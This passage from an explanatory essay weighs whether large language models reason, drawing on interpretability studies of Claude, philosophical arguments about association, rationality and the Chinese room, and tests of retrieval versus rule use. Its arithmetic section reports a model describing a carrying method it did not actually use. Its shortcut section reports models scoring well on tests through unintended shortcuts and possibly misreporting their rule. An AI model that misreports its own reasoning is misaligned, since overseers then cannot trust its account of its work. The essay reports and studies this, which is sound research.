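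Another case from the same study comes closer to weighing evidence. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in her upper abdomen, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude answered "visual disturbances". Its features for preeclampsia were active, although the prompt never named this dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for weaker candidates, such as gallbladder disease, were active too. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's preferred question changed to one about decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease.

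Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that these examples are selective. Their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are among the successes. The replacement model reproduces the original imperfectly. It also takes the original's attention patterns as given, so the graphs do not explain why the model attends to some tokens rather than others. Lindsey and colleagues call the cases "existence proofs". One such case is enough to refute the claim that LLMs never take intermediate steps in their vectors, but we can't tell from it how often they do.

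### Keeping track of who is where

To understand that Jerry lives in Paris and Paul in Rome, a model must bind each city to the right man. Features for Jerry, Paul, Paris and Rome would not be enough, because the same four would be active if Jerry lived in Rome and Paul in Paris. In Fodor's theory, the arrangement of symbols provides this binding.

Millière and Buckner describe a 2023 study in which Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found how language models keep track of which attribute belongs to which thing. On certain tasks, the models add an abstract "binding ID" to the vectors of a thing and its attribute. If a text pairs Jerry with Paris and Paul with Rome, Jerry and Paris would share one ID, and Paul and Rome would share another. The ID has nothing to do with men or cities, much as the structure of a sentence is independent of the words in it.

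The transformer trained on symbolic programs, mentioned earlier, had to trace variables back to their values. If a program set x to 5 and then set y equal to x, the network had to follow the chain from y back to 5. It first used shallow shortcuts that depended on particular contents, and later developed a method that worked for any variables and values. Another study in the survey found that LLMs trained on ordinary text can also form a general circuit for syllogisms, but that their knowledge of the world can override it when the premises lead to an unbelievable conclusion.

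These findings only partly fit either side of the 1988 dilemma. The networks have learned some systematic operations on structured vectors, so they do more than retrieve memorized phrases. But unlike a classical symbol system, an LLM may not apply its rules every time.

### Concepts a model is ready to name

A newer study connects these hidden states with language again. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for states that a Claude model could put into words, whether or not it ever did. Their tool is the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change to a vector in the middle of the network would, on average, change what the model goes on to say:

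J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the vector for token t at layer ℓ, and h_final,t′ is the vector at the last layer for the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first would shift the second. The researchers average it over positions and over a thousand prompts, which gives one matrix for each layer. To read a vector, they multiply it by that matrix and convert the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the words the vector makes the model more likely to say, now or later. A vector might lead to a certain word in one context by accident, so the researchers use the average to find vectors that tend to lead to the word in general.

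Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the part of the model's activity that the lens can describe. Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), gives an example that resembles the Dallas test. The model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The pattern for "spider" appeared partway through the layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

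They also replaced the model's representation of "France" with that of "China" while it was answering questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. The same replacement changed the answers to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. This goes beyond the Dallas result, because four different operations used the same representation. Fodor's theory requires concepts like this, which can be part of many different thoughts.

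The rest of the network can do a lot without the J-space. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model was reading a Spanish passage, the model said the language was French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. It could still continue the passage in fluent Spanish. When they removed the most active contents of the J-space throughout, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. The removal is weaker evidence than the replacements, because almost any damage might hurt harder tasks first, while the replacements changed the answers in predictable ways.

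The J-space is more like a list of the concepts in use than like inner speech or a language of thought. Each J-space pattern corresponds to a word, but the J-space lacks the grammar that inner speech has. As Gurnee and colleagues define it, the J-space consists of sums of a few word patterns, and a sum has no order, so "Jerry loves Paul" and "Paul loves Jerry" would add up to the same thing. The model must represent who loves whom in some other way, perhaps with binding IDs or by storing information at different tokens.

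The list is also incomplete. The basic lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Anthropic has released code so that outsiders can try the method on models with public weights, and *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on one such model. The main results still come from Anthropic's study of its own models.

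### Adding without carrying

In arithmetic, a model's hidden steps can be quite different from the ones a person would write down. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by following two routes at the same time and combining their results to get 95. One route estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses only the final digits and a memorized fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

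When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers found no sign of this method in the graph. As with the hints in the previous section, the model's explanation did not show how it reached its answer, though here the explanation came after the answer.

Each route is a heuristic that cannot solve the problem alone. Together they work if the estimate is close enough, since 95 is the number ending in 5 closest to 92. If the estimate fell below 90, the closest would be 85. The school method needs no estimate and works for numbers of any length.

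The model had done more than memorize sums, however. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is also active in texts that never mention addition. One was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to supply the year. The answer, 1995, comes from adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998. A partial heuristic can thus be quite abstract, and the model can use it wherever the same calculation comes up.

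Networks sometimes learn a single general method. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. The network first memorized its examples, then learned to place the numbers on a circle and add them there. The Othello network seems to lack such a general method. It represents the board, but later research suggests that it chooses its moves with thousands of narrow rules, some of which conflict. A network can have accurate representations without using them in a principled way. Buckner's loose standard for inference allows good heuristics, while Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's requires a logical rule, so the two standards would classify much of this processing differently.

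### Only predicting the next token

Some critics think that none of these discoveries can matter, because everything an LLM computes serves to predict the next token. The simplest version of this objection is the redescription fallacy discussed at the start. Højer (2025) offers a more careful version in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*. He finds that dictionaries and researchers tend to define reasoning as thinking about something in a logical and systematic way, and he argues that this definition does not fit what transformers compute.

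Højer describes a language model as a Markov kernel, which is a function from contexts to probabilities:

κ : X → Δ(V)

X is the set of all texts that fit in the model's context window, V is its vocabulary, and Δ(V) is the set of possible ways to distribute probability over that vocabulary. The next token depends on the current context and nothing else. If such a system were logical, this would show up as two kinds of stability. Changes to the context that preserve its logic should barely change the probabilities, and a conclusion that follows from the context by a valid rule should be nearly certain:

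distance(κ(· | x), κ(· | t(x))) ≤ ε

κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ

Here t is a change that preserves the logic, such as turning Ana's shop into a bakery, and y is the valid conclusion. Suppose a model gives "closed" a probability of 0.95 and "open" 0.05 after reading about the shop, but 0.80 and 0.20 after reading about the bakery. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, or 0.15, so ε must be at least 0.15. The lower of the two probabilities for "closed" is 0.80, so δ must be at least 0.20. A perfectly logical system would have ε and δ both equal to zero.

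Training rewards a model for matching the probabilities in its data and does not require either number to be small. Højer concludes that any apparent logic is a regularity picked up from the data. He would like researchers to replace "reasoning" with "inference", in the statistical sense of generalizing from a sample rather than the philosophical sense.

The argument is weak because the kernel description fits almost anything. A program that applied Ana's rule perfectly to every set of premises that fit in its memory would also be a function from contexts to probabilities, and so would Block's lookup table. The description specifies the output for each input but not how the system produces it, which is what most accounts of reasoning are about. Højer does ask whether the complicated computation inside a transformer should affect the argument. The Dallas experiment is a reason to think that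 it should, since a description of inputs and outputs leaves out the step through Texas.

Højer is right that nothing guarantees a model's consistency, but nothing guarantees a person's either. He cites Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman for the principle that a rational person's decisions should not depend on irrelevant differences, and the two psychologists are famous for showing that people violate it. His two measures are more useful for finding out how consistent a given model is than for denying in advance that any model reasons.

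### What a training goal leaves open

The reply to the simple version of the objection also applies to Højer's: a training goal doesn't determine the process that achieves it. Scott Alexander develops the comparison with evolution in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He admits that the analogy is slightly off, because evolution corresponds more closely to the companies that design AI systems than to the training itself. He finds a better match in predictive coding, an influential theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and correcting itself. A child may learn partly by predicting what her teacher will say after "three plus three is", but she still learns to add.

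Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude writes rhyming poems. In one example, it was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active, and the line it wrote ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". It produced one token at a time, but its choice of tokens depended on a word several tokens ahead. The researchers found such features in about half the poems they examined.

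Some defenders make the stronger claim that good prediction requires reasoning. According to *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, a system that could predict a physicist's novel answer the first time it appeared would have to reason about physics at least as well as the physicist. This is plausible for a system that predicts that well, but a real model can greatly lower its prediction error with memorized passages and rough shortcuts, as the arithmetic case suggests. Most of the text it learns from also contains no new physics.

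The parallel with evolution has the same limit. Natural selection produced people who can do geometry, but it also produced toads, which catch flies using brain states that respond to any small, dark, moving object. Knowing that selection shaped an animal therefore doesn't tell us whether it reasons, and the same is true of knowing that a model learned by prediction. The evidence has to come from studying the model itself on each kind of task.

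The training goal may also matter more than this reply implies. On theories that explain representation by function, what a state represents depends partly on what learning selected it to do. Training on prediction alone might select states only for keeping track of text. Millière and Buckner discuss an argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière that later training on human preferences can give states the function of tracking the world, because it favors states that help make answers factually accurate. On that view, a base model and the chatbot made from it could use the same mechanism to answer the Dallas question, but the mechanism would represent Texas itself only in the chatbot.

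## Association, rationality and understanding

Even if a language model represents Texas on its way from Dallas to Austin, each step could be a mere association. An association is a transition between thoughts that occurs because they have gone together before, whether or not one supports the other. Salt brings pepper to mind because the two are usually on the table together, but salt is no reason to believe anything about pepper. Someone who sees smoke coming from a roof and concludes that there is a fire has made an inference, because the smoke is her reason for the conclusion.

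The thoughts alone don't show which of these has happened. Smoke and fire go together so often that one could bring the other to mind, just as salt brings pepper to mind. Even then, thinking of fire is different from believing there is a fire. A person can associate lawyers with dishonesty, for instance, without believing lawyers are dishonest.

### Reasons and re-pairing

In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) take their account of the difference between association and inference from Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum. In an association, the first thought activates the second directly, through a stored link that has no meaning of its own. A transition between thoughts is a basic inference only if the thoughts have parts, as sentences do; the mind has a built-in rule that applies to them because of how those parts are arranged; and nothing else intervenes to cause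 the transition. A mind can have such a rule and often break it, as long as the rule would describe every transition of the relevant kind if the mind made no slips.

Gottlieb and colleagues don't think the rule has to preserve truth, so on their reading the man who fallaciously concluded from the unlit window that the shop was closed did make an inference.

Nobody can observe a built-in rule directly, so it helps to look at what makes a transition stop. In Mandelbaum's example, a person eats lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, and vomits. From then on the smell makes him feel sick, even if he learns that the fish was poisoned and so knows that lutefisk itself wasn't to blame.

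Further experience can weaken an association, but knowledge can't. In extinction, the two associated things stop occurring together. A dog that salivates at a bell because food used to follow it will gradually stop if the bell keeps ringing without food. In counterconditioning, something good or bad follows instead, as when a shock collar teaches a dog not to leave the yard.

A person can drop an inference as soon as she learns of a reason against it. If the woman looking at the roof learns that a film crew is running a smoke machine behind the house, she stops believing there is a fire, even though she has seen smoke and fire together as often as before.

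### The argument from rationality

The philosophers Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, deny that ChatGPT thinks at all. As Gottlieb and colleagues set it out, their argument has two premises:

1. If LLMs think, they are rational.
2. If LLMs think, they are not rational.
3. So LLMs do not think.

If both premises are true, a thinking LLM would have to be both rational and not rational. The argument is therefore valid, and anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Stoljar and Zhang call a thinker rational if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference correct if the premises entail the conclusion or give it some support.

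They don't claim that the first premise is true by definition, and they accept that people make many mistakes. They defend it by imagining a creature that never responds correctly to its evidence, so that none of its beliefs ever supports another. They think it is better to assume that this creature isn't a thinker than that it is an extraordinarily irrational one.

The second premise depends on what a model's beliefs would be about. Murray Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) argues that a question put to an LLM is really a question about how a text might continue, so someone who asks who first walked on the Moon is asking which words are likely to come next. Stoljar and Zhang similarly hold that a model's evidence would always concern patterns among tokens. A model that treated the tendency of "Neil Armstrong" to follow certain words as a fact about the Moon would be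 confusing a word with the thing it stands for.

The fact that nearly every book names Armstrong is good evidence that he was the first, but only for a reader who knows what the words mean and believes that books are usually right about such things. Stoljar and Zhang allow that a model's conclusions might also be about tokens, in which case its inferences could be correct. They think this helps little, since the model would still be reasoning only about text. But it would be reasoning, so the concession seems to weaken their argument more than they admit.

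The premise also looks weaker given what researchers have found inside networks. Goldstein and Levinstein reject the claim that a system trained to predict words can't represent the world. The Dallas experiment illustrates how one might, because the model's representation of Texas functioned as a belief about the state would.

We can also question a model's rationality by asking whether its beliefs fit together. Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that the probabilities a next-word predictor gives for events in the world are bound to be incoherent. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that it will rain tomorrow and a 50% chance that it won't. If it bets accordingly, it will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and 50 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't. It will spend $1.10 and get back $1 whatever the weather.

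That rules out perfect rationality, but the probabilities people assign are often incoherent too. Stoljar and Zhang require only that most inferences be correct. Stengel-Eskin, Bansal and their co-authors (2024) argue that norms of coherence do apply to some language models. If so, a model with incoherent beliefs is irrational in the way a person might be, whereas a rock is neither rational nor irrational.

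Gottlieb and colleagues dispute the first premise. They point out that an irrational thinker makes incorrect inferences, that these are still inferences, and that anything that makes inferences is thinking. So if LLMs are irrational, they think.

Very different accounts of inference agree that a mistaken inference is still an inference. A reasoner who meets Boghossian's taking condition can take her premises to support a conclusion that they don't support, much as someone who sees a straight stick as bent is still seeing it. Buckner's looser account bases inference on judgments of similarity. He describes lions in the Selous Game Reserve that have learned to attack giraffes whose legs are stuck in a sandy riverbed. A lioness who relies on the resemblance to earlier hunts has still made an inference even if the sand is slightly too shallow and a giraffe kicks her in the head.

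These examples show that thinkers make mistakes, which Stoljar and Zhang never denied, but the creature in their thought experiment gets nothing right. An observer can recognize the lioness's error as an error because her other judgments about giraffes are usually right. If she also stalked boulders and rain clouds, without any pattern, the observer would have little reason to credit her with beliefs about giraffes. The first premise holds up fairly well against this reply, so the argument's main weakness is its second premise.

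### Four ways to change a model

A thinker might also be neither rational nor irrational, if all its thoughts followed one another by association. Gottlieb and colleagues suspect that LLMs are like this. They don't try to show that LLMs have mental states. They argue that if LLMs think at all, they probably think only by association:

1. If a transition changes directly only through extinction or counterconditioning, and not through reasons, it is probably an association.
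2. An LLM's transitions change directly only in those ways.
3. So an LLM's transitions are probably associations.

The word "directly" excludes interventions like brain surgery, which could disrupt an inference as easily as an association. They support the second premise by going through the main ways of changing what a model does.

| Method | Their example | Their classification |
|---|---|---|
| More pretraining | A model trained only on "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" then trains on all of Wikipedia, and comes to follow "sleep" with "peacefully" | Extinction |
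| Training on human ratings | Raters give low scores to "that's a stupid question" until the model stops writing it | Counterconditioning |
| Raising the temperature | A model that always answered "France" begins to vary its wording | Not a direct change |
| Chatting | A user tells the model that Baltimore is not in Texas | Not a change through reasons |

Learning from a prompt is the hardest case for Gottlieb and colleagues. If a prompt pairs 1 with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, and then asks about 4, a model will answer 9. They grant that this looks like real learning and not much like association, but they deny that anything in the prompt can be the model's own reason for its answer. They argue that a thinker has to believe something to act on it, and that an LLM's beliefs, if any, depend on its weights, which don't change during a conversation.

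This is the weakest step in the argument. Gottlieb and colleagues count passing judgments as thoughts, along with lasting beliefs. A man with severe amnesia may be unable to form lasting new beliefs, but if someone tells him about the smoke machine, he has a reason to stop concluding that there is a fire, and he responds to it, at least until he forgets. A judgment might similarly last in a model's vectors for the length of a conversation.

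The first premise also has a problem. Suppose a network had learned Ana's rule about the shop perfectly and applied it to any premises. Its transitions would follow a formal rule, but they would probably still count as associations under this test, because the network learned the rule through training and only more training would remove it. The test therefore makes it hard for any trained network to count as making inferences, even though Gottlieb and colleagues insist that their thesis is not trivially true of every neural network.

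They also mention evidence that transformers lack the structured representations needed for formal rules, including a 2023 paper on whether transformers bind values to variables. However, Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in language models, which is evidence that transformers do have such representations.

### A proof about blicks

A proof with several steps is a better test of whether a model can do more than associate. Suppose a model reads these premises:

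- Every blick is a dran or a fole.
- No dran is hollow.
- Every fole is red.
- This blick is hollow.

The model writes that the blick must be a dran or a fole, that it can't be a dran because it is hollow, and that it is therefore a fole and so red. The user then corrects the second premise, saying that foles are never hollow but drans can be. The blick must now be a dran, and nothing follows about its color, so the model should withdraw its conclusion.

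Because the words are invented, the model can't have learned from its training data that hollow blicks are red. It might associate "fole" with "red" while reading, since they occur in the same sentence. But the correction doesn't change that sentence, and even mentions foles again, so a purely associative thinker should still answer "red". If a model withdraws the conclusion, and does the same when the invented words and the order of the premises change, it is responding to the correction as the woman responded to the smoke machine.

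Gottlieb and colleagues accept that models can respond appropriately to what look like reasons in a conversation, so they might expect the model to pass. They could reply that the correction changed only the prompt, not the model's disposition to move from some thoughts to others. But a good reasoner's disposition wouldn't change either. She follows the same rule before and after the correction, and reaches a different conclusion because the premises have changed.

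They could also say that the model has learned a very abstract association from any premises of the form "p or q" and "not p" to the conclusion q. That would explain the behavior, but a transition that depends only on the form of the premises is close to what Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum mean by an inference. This is a problem for Gottlieb and colleagues, who need association and inference to be different, but not for Buckner, who regards inference as a refined kind of association.

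A proof can be correct and still fail the test. When asked to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, a model may reproduce a proof that appeared thousands of times in its training data, with each line prompting the next, as when a person recalls the words of a song. The claim that LLMs only associate could be true of that proof but false of the one about blicks.

### Explanations that only look inferred

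Inferring fire from smoke is less certain than a proof. Philosophers call this abduction, or reasoning from an effect to a possible cause. A person who comes home to a wet lawn may suppose that it rained, though a sprinkler would also explain it. Inference to the best explanation goes further by comparing the possible explanations and choosing the one that best accounts for everything the reasoner knows. Footprints under the window and a missing laptop, for example, could mean a burglary, or a friend who borrowed the laptop and climbed out, and a careful reasoner would weigh both.

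Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, argue that LLMs only appear to infer the most likely explanation. When a user asks why a car might not start on a cold morning, a model mentions a weak battery and thick engine oil, then says that the battery is the most likely cause. They say the model has seen many such explanations and reproduces their pattern, including the final step of picking one cause. In their view, a person who sees smoke infers a real fire, while a model that reads "smoke" predicts the word "fire". They concede that the model has learned the causal relation "as a linguistic association" and can use it to answer questions about causes.

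A change in the evidence would help to distinguish a real comparison from a familiar form of words. Floridi and colleagues note that some philosophers see inference to the best explanation as an informal version of Bayes' theorem:

P(h | e) ∝ P(e | h) × P(h)

The probability of a hypothesis given the evidence is proportional to how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, multiplied by how probable the hypothesis was beforehand. Suppose 10% of cars have a weak battery and half of those fail to start on a cold morning, while 20% have thick oil and 5% of those fail. Multiplying gives 0.05 for the battery and 0.01 for the oil, so the battery is five times as likely to be the cause. If the owner adds that he replaced the battery last week, the prior probability of a weak battery might fall to 1%. The products are then 0.005 for the battery and 0.01 for the oil, which makes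 the oil twice as likely, but a model that merely repeated the usual diagnosis would still name the battery.

A model that switched to the oil would at least behave as if it had compared the two. In the medical case they studied, Lindsey and colleagues also found some evidence of competing diagnoses inside the network, so the comparison there was not only in the wording.

Floridi and colleagues make a stronger case when they discuss checking. By default, a model can't inspect a car or examine a patient. It also tends to offer an explanation when a sensible person would ask for more information, and it may invent a medical syndrome or cite a study that doesn't exist. Floridi and colleagues recommend treating its answers like the opinion of an anonymous poster on a forum. These are good reasons for caution, but they don't show that the model hasn't reasoned, since a mechanic who answers a letter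 can't inspect the car either and may still have reasoned about it.

They extend their conclusion to reasoning models because the hidden working of GPT-5.1, the newest GPT model when they wrote, also consists of predicted tokens. This is true, but it describes what the model produces, not how the network arrives at it. They add that if a later model of this type incorporated an "abduction engine", that would only reinforce their point that current LLMs lack one. With this reasoning, they could count every success by a future model in their favor.

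### Simulated reasoning

Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, start from a similar description but conclude that the models do reason. They agree that reasoning models imitate a person thinking out loud, and they doubt that the models understand what they write. But the models also test the reasoning paths they produce, correct some of their errors and get new information from their own output. Kempt and Lavie define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity. They think reasoning in this sense can be purely behavioral, and that understanding is useful but not required.

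Kempt and Lavie compare this with how people learn. Children learn a good deal by copying others before they grasp the principles, and adults rely on shortcuts they couldn't justify. For this reason, they want to drop the phrase "stochastic parrot", which Emily Bender and colleagues introduced in 2021 for systems that recombine words by probability without understanding them. Kempt and Lavie think the phrase suited earlier models but now encourages the public to underestimate the technology's capabilities and risks.

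Kempt and Lavie also list the limits of simulated reasoning. The models lack common sense and grounding, a connection between their words and experience of the world. This makes their reasoning brittle. An unusual input can derail it, and an early mistake can carry through to the answer. Such failures are a reason to check a model's work, but Kempt and Lavie don't think they show that no reasoning took place. Few people could solve all the problems critics use to test these models.

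Judged by behavior alone, Block's lookup table would also meet the definition. The words "one's own intellectual capacity" might exclude it, because the capacity belonged to whoever wrote the entries. But then the definition depends on how the system produces its behavior, so it isn't purely behavioral. Kempt and Lavie would do better to say that testing and correcting one's own steps is a kind of process, which a reasoning model may have and a lookup table lacks.

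The philosopher John Searle had objected to this sort of position long before, observing that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. A simulated calculation, however, does produce a real sum. If reasoning is like rain, imitating it isn't enough, and the imitation might lack understanding.

### The Chinese room

Searle's best-known argument comes from his 1980 paper "Minds, Brains, and Programs". A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He uses the rulebook to choose which characters to pass back, based on the shapes of the characters he receives. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, so the people outside believe that someone in the room understands Chinese, but the man has no idea what the questions or answers mean.

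Searle argues that the man does everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet doesn't understand Chinese. He concludes that running a program isn't enough to produce understanding, however good the answers are.

According to the systems reply, the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese, even though the man does not. In a language model, the chips that multiply the numbers do the man's job, and hardly anyone thinks that the chips understand. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

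That answer assumes that if the man's head contained an understanding of Chinese, he would know about it. This isn't obvious, because the imagined feat is far beyond any person. If a model has 100 billion weights and uses each once per token, a man doing one multiplication per second would need more than 3,000 years to produce a single token. Our intuitions about such a mind deserve little trust. The systems reply shows that the man's ignorance doesn't settle whether the system understands, though it doesn't prove that the system does.

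Even if Searle is right about understanding, that alone doesn't rule out reasoning. Anyone who followed the proof about blicks reasoned about them without knowing what a blick is. They had to know what "every", "or" and "no" mean, but that takes much less understanding than knowing what a sentence is about. On Shea's or Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, a system that applies the right rule to the form of the premises may need no more understanding than that. Broome would disagree, because he thinks reasoning works on meanings.

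*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* makes the stronger claim that a model's sentences have no meaning. It argues that a system trained on text alone has no information about the things words refer to, so it can't intend to refer to them. If that is right, a model's chain of thought contains no premises or conclusions except those a human reader supplies. Many current models also train on images, so the argument doesn't apply to them in this form. Text alone may also carry information about what it describes, since the Othello network learned to represent the board from nothing but lists of moves.

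### Consciousness and moral status

Showing that a language model reasons would not show that it is conscious, meaning that there is something it feels like to be the model. Gottlieb and colleagues assume that thinking can be entirely nonconscious, and Siegel's post-office example suggests that people sometimes make inferences without being aware of it. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) finds no decisive argument against crediting LLMs with minds, and notes that the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend AI cognition while staying neutral about consciousness.

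Searle argued that an unconscious state counts as mental only if it could, in principle, become conscious. If so, a system that could never be conscious would have no thoughts and could not reason in the full sense. On this view, no one could establish that a model reasons without first having evidence that it is conscious. A good proof written by the model could not supply that evidence, because a system with no mental states might produce the same proof.

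The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory, in which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues borrowed the term for the part of a Claude model's activity that its multi-step reasoning depended on. If the theory is correct and applies to machines, the same mechanism could be evidence for both reasoning and consciousness. Block, who invented the lookup machine, has long argued that having information available for reasoning is different from feeling anything, and the J-space experiments tested only availability.

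Whether a model reasons is a separate question from whether it has moral status, which means mattering morally for its own sake. Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that what matters in our treatment of animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. On his view, a model that could prove every theorem but felt nothing would have no moral status. Reasoning isn't necessary for moral status either, since a newborn baby's pain matters even though she can't follow a proof.

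Immanuel Kant connected reason with moral status. He held that rational beings are ends in themselves and that nobody may treat them merely as means. But he meant beings that can set their own ends and act on moral principles, which requires much more than deducing the color of a blick. In their 2024 report *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues consider both consciousness and robust agency as possible grounds for an AI system's moral status. Someone who thinks agency is enough would want to know whether a model pursues goals of its own over time, and a model can complete a proof on request without having any such goals.

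## Retrieving familiar solutions or applying a rule

A model that recites the textbook proof that there are infinitely many primes may only be remembering it. Some critics suspect that most of what reasoning models do is like this, even when the problem looks new. Their argument is roughly as follows:

1. Someone who solves problems by applying a rule can still apply it when the surface details change.
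2. Language models often fail when the details of a familiar problem change.
3. So language models don't apply rules to these problems. They retrieve solutions from their training.

Melanie Mitchell uses addition to explain the first premise in *Can Large Language Models Reason?* Someone who can reason about addition can work out 23 + 37 or any other sum, and once they learn about number bases, they can quickly learn to add in a new one. In base nine, they carry at nine instead of ten. To add 36 and 45, they add 6 and 5 to get eleven, which is one nine and two left over, so they write 2 and carry 1. The next column is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 82. Someone who had only memorized base-ten sums would say 81.

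The first premise can't mean that a person with a rule never makes mistakes, since everyone does. The second is a claim about particular models, so it can go out of date.

### Approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati draws a more careful conclusion. He told Quanta Magazine that his working hypothesis is that a reasoning model performs "approximate retrieval" on its training data, which he places between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. Approximate retrieval assembles a plausible answer from material that resembles the question, whereas exact retrieval, as in Block's lookup table, returns a stored text. He compares the chain of thought to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory. Related words may help, but the exact words hardly matter as long as they bring up something useful.

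The hypothesis predicts that a model will do best on problems that resemble many of its training examples. It should do worse as the resemblance weakens, even if the problems are no harder for someone who knows the rule. More training should extend the range of problems a model can solve without giving it the rule, so each new model should still fail on problems outside that range. Kambhampati calls the limit of that range the "inference horizon".

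He also thinks the hypothesis explains why reasoning models have improved so steadily in mathematics and programming, where developers can automatically check results and reward the correct ones. But a model that was learning real rules would improve fastest in the same subjects, for the same reason. We'd also expect the horizon to move outward if a model had learned the rule and was getting better at carrying it out. The effect of resemblance is therefore the most useful prediction to test.

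### Familiar problems with the details changed

The early evidence mostly supported Kambhampati. Mitchell describes a study by Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues, who knew what text their models had trained on. The models were much better at arithmetic when the numbers in the problem appeared often in that text. Horace He gave GPT-4 programming problems from before and after 2021, when its training data ended. GPT-4 solved all ten of the older problems and none of the ten newer ones.

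Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested the second premise more directly with "counterfactual tasks". They took a task that a model did well and changed one of its conventions, so that the same ability would still be enough but the training data would contain fewer similar examples. For instance, the programming language Python numbers the items in a list from 0. Wu and colleagues told GPT-4 about ThonPy, an imaginary language identical to Python except that it counts from 1. In the list "orange", "banana", "apple", item 1 is "banana" in Python and "orange" in ThonPy. GPT-4 predicted very accurately what Python programs would print, but was much less accurate for ThonPy. It also did much worse at judging whether chess moves were legal when the knights and bishops had swapped starting positions. Asking it to think step by step did not remove the difference.

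A programmer who switched to ThonPy would also make some mistakes out of habit, but she could correct them by rereading the one changed rule. GPT-4 had that rule in its prompt and still made mistakes, which is good evidence that its ability to work out what code does depended partly on Python's usual rules. But GPT-4 often did better than chance on the altered tasks, so its mistakes aren't evidence of pure retrieval. Wu and colleagues concluded that memorization and reasoning can coexist on a continuum.

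Researchers at Apple applied a similar idea to school arithmetic in GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates new versions of word problems by changing details such as names and numbers. A child who can work out how many apples Sophie has left should also be able to work out how many pears Omar has left.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, before reasoning models, and a more recent test had a different result. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro problems about rearranging stacks of blocks. Because such problems are common in textbooks, the researchers also rewrote them as abstract problems about connected points, with no mention of blocks or gravity. The model's performance stayed high, which the researchers took as a strong sign that it was genuinely reasoning about the structure of the problem.

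That result is evidence against retrieval that depends on the wording, but weaker evidence against retrieval in general, since a model's training data also contains many problems about connected points. But recognizing that two differently worded problems have the same structure, and then solving both, is much of what the critics said models couldn't do.

### Right answers from shortcuts

Changing a problem's details exposes a bad method only if the method then fails. A model can also get the right answer by a rule nobody intended. Quanta Magazine reports that Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute found reasoning models using superficial shortcuts to score extremely well on carefully designed tests, including a collection of analogy-like visual puzzles.

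Suppose a puzzle shows several pictures before and after a change, and the solver has to make the same change to a new picture. The designer's intended rule is "remove the smallest shape," but in every example the smallest shape is also red. A model that learns "remove the red shape" will match all the examples, and it will solve the new picture too if the smallest shape there is red. Its score would then be the same as if it had learned the intended rule. To find out which rule it learned, someone would have to change the colors or ask the model, which might misreport its rule.

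Shortcuts of this kind are a different problem from retrieval. A model that removes the red shape from a picture it has never seen is applying a rule, and could be making an inference by Broome's standard, which allows bad rules. But it lacks the concept the test was supposed to measure. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that people want the right answer for the right reason because otherwise they can't trust the system on the next problem.

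### Apple's four puzzles

The best-known test of whether reasoning models can apply a rule is in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which opened this dispute. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues chose puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules. They distrusted mathematics competitions because models might have been trained on the questions. People did better on the 2025 edition of one American competition than on the 2024 edition, but models did worse, which suggests that some of the 2024 questions were in the models' training data.

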